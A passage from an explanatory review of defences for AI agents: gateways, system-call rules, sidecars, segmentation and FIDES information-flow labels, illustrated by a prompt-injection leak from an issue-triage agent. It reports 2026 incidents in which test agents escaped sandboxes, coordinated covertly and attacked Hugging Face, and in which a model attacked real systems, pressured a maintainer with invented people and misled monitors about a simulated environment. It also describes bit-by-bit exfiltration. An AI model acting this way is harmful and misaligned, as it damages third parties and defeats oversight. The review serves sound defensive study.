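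The network blocks outbound traffic by default, and the planner can reach only the cluster's name server, the model provider and a tool gateway. It can't connect to the API server, the part of Kubernetes that receives every change to the cluster. The planner therefore can't restart the service itself and has to send its request to the gateway.

The gateway sends the call, including its arguments, to a policy engine for a decision. The arguments matter because running three copies of a service is routine, but running zero copies switches it off. Podala Narasimha's sample policy refuses any request for zero copies and requires a person to approve restarts in production. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines the tool if the description changes. The model reads these descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so attackers can hide instructions in them.

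The gateway holds the restart call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for another. Resilient Cyber lists human checkpoints among the soft boundaries, but this one is a hard boundary because the gateway enforces it whether or not the model requests approval.

After approval, the gateway passes the call to a tool server, a separate program that holds the necessary credentials. The tool server sends the change to the Kubernetes API server, which checks the account's permissions and then applies an admission policy, a set of rules about the content of a change. Monitoring software records each step, from the alert to the final change, in a single trace.

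A restart doesn't need a sandbox, but if the planner had written a diagnostic script, it would have run in one created for that session, with no credentials, no outside network access and strict limits on memory and storage. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape. The architecture adds a barrier with either gVisor, which handles a program's requests in a substitute kernel, or Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine. A monitor also kills any process in the sandbox that tries to open a credential file.

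### Gaps between the sample policies

Podala Narasimha's sample policies are illustrative and don't fit together perfectly. The admission policy is supposed to catch a dangerous change if the gateway is misconfigured, but as printed, it applies only to service accounts in the agents' part of the cluster. The agents can't reach the API server. The changes come from tool servers, which have accounts in a different part, so the policy would ignore them. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere that admission rules should also cover tool accounts, so the fix is simple, but an operator who copied the sample would lack the second check.

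The gateway's sample policy also conflicts with the architecture's rules on autonomy. Those rules allow an agent to restart services automatically during development, but the sample policy blocks every restart outside production. This mistake is safe, but it would annoy developers, who might then loosen the policy too much.

The sample network policy has a more dangerous gap, because it lets an agent look up any domain name. A lookup for a domain that an attacker owns normally reaches the attacker's name server. A compromised agent process could therefore leak a secret by encoding it in the names it looks up, without opening a forbidden connection. The operator can prevent this by restricting lookups to approved names.

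### The issue-triage agent on the same cluster

Suppose the project's owner moves the triage agent to this cluster, fixes the sample policies and puts its four tools behind the gateway. The server for `post_comment` has to reach GitHub, so the owner permits that connection.

The attacker's issue produces the same three calls as before, and the policy allows them all. The call to `post_comment` has the right project, the right issue number and the defect list in its body. The gateway forwards it, and the list leaves the cluster through the permitted connection to GitHub. An egress rule that blocks every other destination on the internet does not stop this. The sandbox doesn't help either, because the agent never runs any code.

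Podala Narasimha sets a stricter rule for passwords and keys. Tool servers use them on the agent's behalf and never include them in a result, so the agent can't leak them. The defect list can't be protected this way if the agent has to compare it with new reports.

The combined identity is one of two parts of the architecture that could stop the leak. If the triage agent worked with the authority of the person who filed the issue, `read_file` would fail for a stranger, who has no right to see the defect list. But the agent would also be unable to recognise known defects for anyone outside the team, so the owner would probably run it under the project's identity instead, as the architecture does for automated alerts. That would remove the protection.

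The other is approval, which the owner could require for every comment. The gateway would then show a maintainer the exact text before publication. This would stop the leak if the maintainer read the text carefully, which becomes less likely as approval fatigue sets in.

Podala Narasimha also acknowledges that the architecture can't close the connection to an outside model provider, which receives the defect list even if a maintainer rejects the comment.

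### No measurements, and four missing standards

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* is a design study. Podala Narasimha evaluates the architecture by matching ten types of threat to its layers and working through four attacks on paper, but does not measure attack success, delay or cost. The paper proposes experiments to measure these. One would run the same attacks with no controls, with each layer alone and with all the layers together. Another would switch off the upper layers to see whether the lower ones still prevent the harm, which would quickly expose the gap in the admission policy.

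The few performance figures in the paper come from cloud providers and describe single components. Google offers sandboxes that start in under a second because it prepares them in advance. Microsoft warns that its filter for outgoing connections may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each pod, the basic unit that Kubernetes runs. A triage agent makes a handful of calls per issue, so it would stay far below that limit, and waiting for a maintainer would probably add far more delay than the security software. Installation may take more work on some platforms. Amazon's Kubernetes service, for example, has no managed sandbox and can't filter outgoing connections by hostname, so operators have to add both.

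Podala Narasimha lists four standards that don't yet exist:

- *A common format for authorisation requests.* Without one, a policy written for one gateway may not work with another.
- *Signed and versioned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol*, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway's fingerprints show that a description has changed, but not whether the tool's real author changed it.
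- *A way to pass a user's identity along a chain of agents.* The combined token works for one agent, but a tool at the end of a longer chain may not know whose authority it should check.
- *Conventions for recording an agent's reasoning in traces.* An investigator can follow the calls across different products more easily than the reasons for them.

The missing identity standard probably matters most for segmentation, because splitting one powerful agent into several weaker ones creates more handovers, and the original user's limits can get lost at each one.

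### ClawLess and rules on system calls

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) enforce their rules at a lower level, on system calls. A program makes a system call to have the operating system open a file, send data or start another program. An agent can't affect its machine without making system calls, however cleverly an attacker has manipulated it. Lu and colleagues assume that every agent will eventually turn malicious and be capable of sophisticated attacks.

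Their model divides a machine into entities, such as files, processes and network sockets (the endpoints through which programs exchange data). It also has three scopes: the monitor that enforces the rules, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. If P(*e*, Agent) is the set of permissions the agent has on entity *e*, the basic rule is:

P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

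The sandbox can never have a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent can never have one that the monitor lacks. The Visible permission lets an agent refer to something without reading it. With it, the triage agent could use its GitHub token without the token's text ever entering its context window.

Fixed permissions deal badly with leaks. If an agent may read a secret file and also write to an outgoing socket, it can copy the secret out. A fixed policy has to forbid one or the other from the start, even for runs in which the agent never opens the file. Lu and colleagues solve this by making the permissions depend on time. For a sensitive file *f* and an outgoing socket *s*, they write a rule of this form:

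Read ∈ P(*f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(*s*, Agent))

The box means "at all later times". Once the agent has read the file at time *t*, it may no longer send anything through the socket.

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, looks for settings that break the rules, such as permission to run a downloaded script outside the sandbox. A compiler then translates the policy into rules for individual system calls. This takes care because a permission can correspond to many calls, some of which can need other permissions too. The Linux call `sendfile`, for example, can copy a file straight to a socket, so it requires permission to read the file and to write to the socket. Small programs in the kernel check each call as it happens, and the operator can replace these programs without stopping the agent.

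For the triage agent, the time-dependent rule works like a policy that refuses `post_comment` once `read_file` has run. It stops the leak, but it also blocks every useful reply about a known defect. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent would also stop working as soon as it read the list, because every request to the model goes through an outgoing socket. The owner would have to run the model locally or exempt the connection to its provider.

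The hijacked agent could also get around the rule by copying the defects into the triage log, which is an ordinary file. In a later run with a fresh context, the agent could read the log and post its contents without opening the protected file. Preventing this would require marking the log as sensitive as soon as the agent copied anything sensitive into it.

Lu and colleagues describe their policies as formally verified, but the verification does not cover the software that enforces them. They assume this software is free of flaws while conceding that no such software exists. They report no attacks against ClawLess and no measurements of its overhead. They compare the vulnerability records of existing products instead. Docker, a common container system, had 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years, and the type of substitute kernel they use had one. However, Docker is also far more popular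 and attracts more scrutiny.

### Enforcement beside each agent

Egress rules and system-call rules don't assess what a message means. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out that controls on connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. The triage leak is an example of such oversharing.

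In August 2026, Tran and colleagues proposed placing a sidecar beside each agent, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent sends to tools, other agents and outside services. The sidecar can allow a message, remove part of it, block it or ask a person. A central control plane writes the policies and distributes them to the sidecars, out of the agents' reach. Tran and colleagues borrow this arrangement from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them.

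The sidecar sends clear-cut requests to a rule engine and requests that depend on context to a semantic engine. For the semantic engine, Tran and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, whom or what the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared. For example, it may be appropriate to send medical details to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service.

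For the triage agent, the sender is a project's assistant, the recipient is the public, and the information describes unpatched security holes. A rule against that combination would block the leak but still let the agent confirm that the team knows about a crash. Such a rule is much closer to what the owner wants than one based on GitHub's address.

The difficulty is establishing what type of information a comment contains. If the draft carries a reliable label, the sidecar can apply a fixed rule. Otherwise the semantic engine has to infer the type from the text and context. Tran and colleagues criticise other systems for leaving such judgements to a model, which makes enforcement probabilistic, but their own control plane distributes a list of approved models for semantic evaluation. They also acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to the engine. For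 instance, an injected instruction could make the agent describe the defect list as already public.

The sidecar inspects only outgoing messages. Tran and colleagues would like to check incoming messages too, but a malicious sender can hide or fake the information the check would need. They also haven't settled how to handle agents that create other agents while they work, and they call the architecture a starting point for research. Like Podala Narasimha and Lu and colleagues, they have not measured its overhead.

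### Separation between agents

Organisations that run several agents also have to decide what those agents may send each other. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), which develops shared software and standards for the financial industry, has a control for this purpose called *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*. Under this control, each type of agent gets its own container or virtual machine, user account, credentials, stored memory and temporary files. FINOS also calls for a separate encryption key for each type's stored data, so one type's key can't unlock another's data.

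A matrix then lists which types of agent may contact which others, and filters restrict their messages to authorised data types and formats. FINOS warns that these measures can slow down work shared by several agents and are complicated to maintain, but it gives no figures. It also suggests having additional agents monitor the others when there are too many messages for people to review. Those monitors would read text that an attacker may have written, so they would also need protection from prompt injection.

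On the software project, the triage log connects the triage agent to the coding agent, even though the two never message each other directly. A strict filter could limit each log entry to an issue number, a category and the number of a matching defect. An attacker would then have no room to write an instruction for the coding agent.

The same method can reduce the original leak if the owner splits the triage agent in two. A matching agent would read the issue and the defect list but could not post anything. A replying agent would read the issue and post comments but have no access to the list. The filter would allow only a yes or no between them, indicating whether the team knows about the problem.

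An attacker could still hijack both agents, but each public reply would reveal only one yes-or-no answer about the defect list. For example, a malicious issue could tell the matching agent to answer yes if the first letter of the first defect comes before *m*. Ordinary computer text uses eight yes-or-no values per character, so an attacker would need about 800 issues to recover one 100-character entry, or fewer with a more compact encoding. A limit of 30 replies an hour would spread those issues over nearly 27 hours, giving a maintainer a good chance of noticing them.

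## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and failed isolation in testing

Splitting one agent into two, as in the last example, works only if the filter is the sole connection between them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents run by OpenAI were taking a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox. The agents found a connection that OpenAI had not intended, a service that the sandboxes shared, and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

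Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the whole episode. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The evidence on earlier warnings and later containment therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

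### One service across two boundaries

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some using its GPT-5.6 Sol model and others a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service inside its research network. The service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many of the sandboxes used the same credential to access it. It was part of what Rose and colleagues call an implicit trust zone, shared by agents that had no reason to trust each other.

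Little separated the agents from one another. When they began leaving each other notes during training in May, they used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit a flaw. Agents have to download files to install packages, but they don't need to leave messages, so removing their ability to write would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in July first noticed each other from traces of ordinary package downloads. A separate package store for each run would have removed those traces too.

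OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

OpenAI also gave each run its own container, much as MITRE recommends. But the notes were stored in the shared service, so they outlasted the runs that wrote them. On 19 July, agents using a different research model regained administrator control of the service with the help of material that earlier agents had left there.

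### How the attack grew

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for other routes, and some found the board.

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one coordinating agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. A few refused, giving ethical reasons.

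The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had the right flag but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack could not improve any scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, protecting the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main incentive to attack.

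### Missed warnings and late containment

| Date in 2026 | Agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help in the package service | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert but let the test continue |
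| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | Took it offline, removed the shared credential and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had restarted its security tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | Received an alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

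The repair in early July fixed the flaws that the responders knew about, but the agents still shared a service with a route to the internet. They were back online less than two days after the rebuilt service started. Removing the shared credential didn't stop the messages, because agents could still write to parts of the new service without logging in.

OpenAI already had much of the information it needed. On 27 June, responders had linked an alert to agents using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. This part of the problem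 concerned who had to be told and who could stop a run, and better sandboxing would not have solved it.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI exposed them on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

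On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and blocked outgoing connections from the sandboxes. OpenAI recorded the whole research family of models as shut down by 23 July, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

### Misconfigured and absent boundaries

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests took place in an environment built by a partner, Irregular. Anthropic said in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break through a boundary to get out. In one case, a malicious software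 package that Claude published ran on 15 real systems.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The office of US Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter because the earliest case known at the time, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

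In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It revised that view on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model continued to take harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection let the model reach real systems but doesn't fully explain why it attacked them.

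In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a security test in July. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, notes that the agents were not told how they were allowed to use it. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

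Clearer instructions might not have been enough. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) covers reviews that the Institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. The Institute found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The choice of model matters, but an operator can't know in advance how a new model will behave.

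Each cause calls for a different check:

- An *absent* boundary will pass a technical test, because the system is working as designed. Somebody has to ask beforehand whether the agent needs the connection and what could happen if it misuses it.
- A *misconfigured* boundary is easier to find. Trying to reach an outside address from Irregular's environment before the test should have revealed the open connection.
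- A boundary that is *present but fails* can pass the same connection test, as OpenAI's would have. Finding the weakness takes a determined attempt to break out, and limiting the damage takes a second barrier that doesn't share the flaw.

### Evidence for ordinary agents

In all these cases, highly capable models were running without their usual safeguards and had been instructed to attack computer systems. No outsider hijacked them through prompt injection. The cases therefore can't show how often a business agent would escape its sandbox, or how often an attacker could take control of one. They also have little bearing on the triage leak, which can happen without a sandbox escape.

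The missing safeguards may make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and surrounding software could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own cases "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". Both companies are assessing their own products, and OpenAI measured behaviour in a hacking test, where attacks on infrastructure are much more likely than in office work.

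One episode from the message board does resemble prompt injection. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. The coding agent could also mistake an entry in the triage log for authorisation, even if it and the triage agent had separate sandboxes.

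### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and is adding two independent layers of network control, so that one compromised service should no longer open a path to the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

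Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that checks tool calls before they run and blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. The last check addresses a problem in both companies' incidents, where agents strayed from the assigned task after failing to make progress on it.

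The two companies' results differ on how far monitoring can help. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve detection of this behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well its monitors would catch something new. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviours in its own cases. But separate monitors that review the models' reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because they relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's own explanation is therefore not a fully independent safeguard.

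Outside scrutiny has also widened. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on 16 October that Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-level access to its systems for safety reviews. Such access could let them examine how a company handles warnings as well as how its agents behave. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the July incident.

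## FIDES: security labels that follow data through an agent

Information-flow control targets the triage leak itself, which can happen without a sandbox escape. Software labels each piece of data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before the agent acts. FIDES does this for agents that call tools. Microsoft researchers described it in 2025, and Microsoft released it to developers in May 2026.

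### Secrecy, integrity and the lattice

The method comes from military computing. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula modelled a computer that held files at several levels of classification. Under their rules, nobody may read a file above their own clearance, and a program working with secret files may not write to a less secret one. The second rule, "no write down", guards against programs more than people, since an officer with the necessary clearance might run a program that quietly copies secrets into an unclassified file. An agent that has just read a malicious issue could leak data in much the same way.

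Later in the decade, Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity, the trustworthiness of data. In his strict version, a trusted program may not read untrusted data, and an untrusted program may not change trusted data. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. FIDES treats an agent's context window roughly this way.

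Dorothy Denning gave the general form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means data labeled *a* may flow to a place labeled *b*. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

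### Two labels and a check before each call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or private). Trusted ⊑ untrusted, and public ⊑ private. The join keeps the more restrictive value of each pair:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

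Neither of the two inputs is stricter than the other overall, so a single scale from harmless to dangerous could not represent them.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the join of two such labels is the set of people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. Here the label guards against an accidental leak, with no attacker involved.

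Language models make the join rule severe. In an ordinary program, a developer can trace which variables affect a result, but nobody can reliably tell which part of a context window shaped a model's output. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that all of it did:

ℓ(context) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of everything the model has read so far in the run.

Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. For an action with consequences, let ℓ(*f*) be the label of the context in which the model chose tool *f*, and let ℓ(*a*₁) to ℓ(*a*ₙ) be the labels of the arguments. The engine allows the call only if:

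integrity of [ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ)] = trusted

For a tool that sends data out, let *S* be the people who may read the data and *R* the people who would receive it. The engine allows the call only if:

*R* ⊆ *S*

The confidentiality policy doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can get out of it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces a simpler version for Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Each tool declares the most confidential context it tolerates and whether it accepts an untrusted one. The engine allows a call if:

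confidentiality(context) ⊑ ceiling(tool), and either integrity(context) = trusted or the tool accepts untrusted context

As in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, no language model is involved in this decision. The owner can configure the engine to request human approval instead of refusing.

### The issue-triage agent, label by label

In Microsoft's sample code, `read_issue` marks an issue from a public project as untrusted and public. `read_file` marks everything it returns as private. `write_file` refuses an untrusted context, and `post_comment` has a ceiling of public. Microsoft's attacker asks for a file of secret keys, but the labels work the same way for the defect list:

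| Step | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | – | trusted, public | – |
| `read_issue` | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allow |
| `read_file` (defect list) | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allow |
| `write_file` (triage log) | – | untrusted, private | refuse, because the context is untrusted |
| `post_comment` | – | untrusted, private | refuse, because the context is private |

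The engine allows the agent to read the defect list, even if the attacker's paragraph prompted it, because reading the list doesn't reveal it to anyone outside. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe what passes between the agent and the model. Bell and LaPadula's rules would stop a program without clearance from reading the list. FIDES instead raises the context's label and applies the restriction when the agent tries to publish. If the engine refused the read, the agent could never look up a defect for a member of the public. But some reads, such as web searches, can leave traces that outsiders see, so a search tool needs a ceiling too.

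The engine refuses the comment whatever it contains, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent translate or paraphrase the list. It also blocks the comment "We know about this crash", just as a ban on comments after `read_file` would, and it blocks the harmless log entry. With these settings, the agent can answer an issue by itself only if it hasn't opened the defect list, and it needs a person's approval for every log entry.

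Microsoft's introduction describes a stricter rule: FIDES refuses `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in the context. The sample code sets only the confidentiality ceiling. That makes more sense for this agent, because the stricter rule would prevent it from ever answering anyone. But it also lets an attacker make the agent post any public text, such as a link to malware, as long as the agent hasn't read anything private.

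Labels also stop private data from leaking through the triage log, which the time-dependent rule in ClawLess failed to do. `read_file` marks the log as private too, so a later run can't publish it. Trust labels are harder to preserve between runs. If a maintainer approves a log entry that contains the attacker's text, the sample code will mark that text as trusted the next time an agent reads the log. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, stored data keeps its label, which would prevent this.

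An observer may also be able to infer private data from the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, which covers only private data that passes directly into a public place. Suppose the owner adds a tool that closes issues and gives it no ceiling because the tool carries no text. An attacker could file ten issues describing possible defects and have the agent close those that aren't on the list. The issues still open would reveal the real defects. To rule out such inferences entirely, the owner would have to forbid every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive as a general rule, but a cautious owner can apply the restriction to individual tools.

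### Hiding the issue behind a variable

The trouble in the first run began when the issue entered the context window, so an alternative is to keep it out. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Costa and colleagues credit him with the idea. CaMeL is a related design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as running model-written plans through an interpreter that enforces policies.

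*When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler's 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, recommends a similar separation to companies. Brauchler leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, and his premise is that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input. In his example, a customer asks for a raincoat, and a model with few privileges reads the product reviews, which anyone can write, and recommends one coat. The model that can make purchases sees the coat's identification number and a placeholder for the reviews, so an instruction in a malicious review to buy a hundred books never reaches it. The review could still influence which coat the customer gets, so it helps that Brauchler has the customer confirm the purchase.

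FIDES adds labels to this arrangement. It hides a tool result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the main model still sees everything else. The hidden text goes into a variable, and the main model can pass the variable's name to a tool without reading the contents. It can also put a question to the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues include that form in the label, because a yes or no carries far less information than free text. With the paper's full design, the triage agent could work like this:

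| Step | What the main model sees | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | the name `#issue` | trusted, public |
| `read_file` (defect list) | the name `#defects` | trusted, public |
| Quarantined model compares the two | the name `#match` | trusted, public |
| Main model opens `#match` | "yes" | untrusted, private, but only a yes or no |

The engine can now allow `post_comment` if the policy treats one private, untrusted yes or no as harmless enough to publish. The agent can then post "We know about this crash." Allowing this declassifies the secret. For integrity, it is what security researchers call endorsement, a decision to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The agent could fill in its log in a similar way if the quarantined model had to choose a defect number from a fixed list.

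The attacker can still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer. Each answer also reveals one bit about the defect list, as it did when the owner split the agent in two.

These protections can fail if the policy ignores the labels of a call's arguments. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, the policy for email and some other tools did this. It allowed them to send private data whenever the model chose the call in a trusted context, on the reasoning that no attacker could have prompted it. Suppose the triage agent used this policy and asked the quarantined model to write the reply in free text. The attacker's paragraph could make the quarantined model include the defect list. The main model, which hasn't seen the text, would pass it to `post_comment` from a still-trusted context, and the engine would allow the call. Including the arguments' labels in the check, as in the first formula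 above, prevents this.

Microsoft's release hides untrusted results by default but leaves trusted private ones visible. The defect list therefore still makes the context private, and the engine still blocks the comment. Hiding the issue keeps the attacker's paragraph from the main model, but it requires a second model call and working from summaries. Microsoft's later *Information-flow control* lists restricted answers only as future work.

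### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker hides in data the agent will read. The tester pairs each user task with every injection task in the same setting. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

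AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a data field as untrusted if any injection task used it. They ran FIDES and a basic agent, with and without the label checks, and averaged five runs. The attacker's text named the tools needed for the attack. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2024, so the completion rates are now mostly of historical interest.

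With GPT-4o and no checks, the basic agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted none for either. AgentDojo still reported 20 for the basic agent and 3 for FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and rejected them. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a call that the engine blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed what the agent told its user, for instance by making it recommend a particular hotel. The result therefore shows only that FIDES stopped every attack that its policies forbade. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the defence.

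Safety considerably reduced usefulness. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic agent, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
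| o1, basic agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic agent, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same checks. With o1, it was 16 points higher than that agent but 23 points lower than an unprotected one. About 6 of those 23 points came from the extra work of handling variables, since FIDES without checks averaged 77.6 per cent, and the other 17 came from the checks. A better model can reduce the loss from handling variables, but it can do less about the loss from the checks, because some refusals are correct under the policy.

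Many of the banking failures were of this kind. The user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the engine blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains. They make up 5 per cent of the workspace tasks but over 40 per cent of those in banking and Slack. Issue triage is also data-dependent, because the text of the issue determines what the agent should do. The restricted yes-or-no answers would help most here, but Costa and colleagues did not test them because few AgentDojo tasks need them. Their results therefore don't cover the version of FIDES that would suit the triage agent best.

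One successful run is as concerning for an owner as the failures. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged by the amount alone and never opened the hidden description, so its context stayed trusted and the engine allowed the change. The agent broke no rule, but it made its decision without the relevant evidence.

### Leaks through ordinary requests

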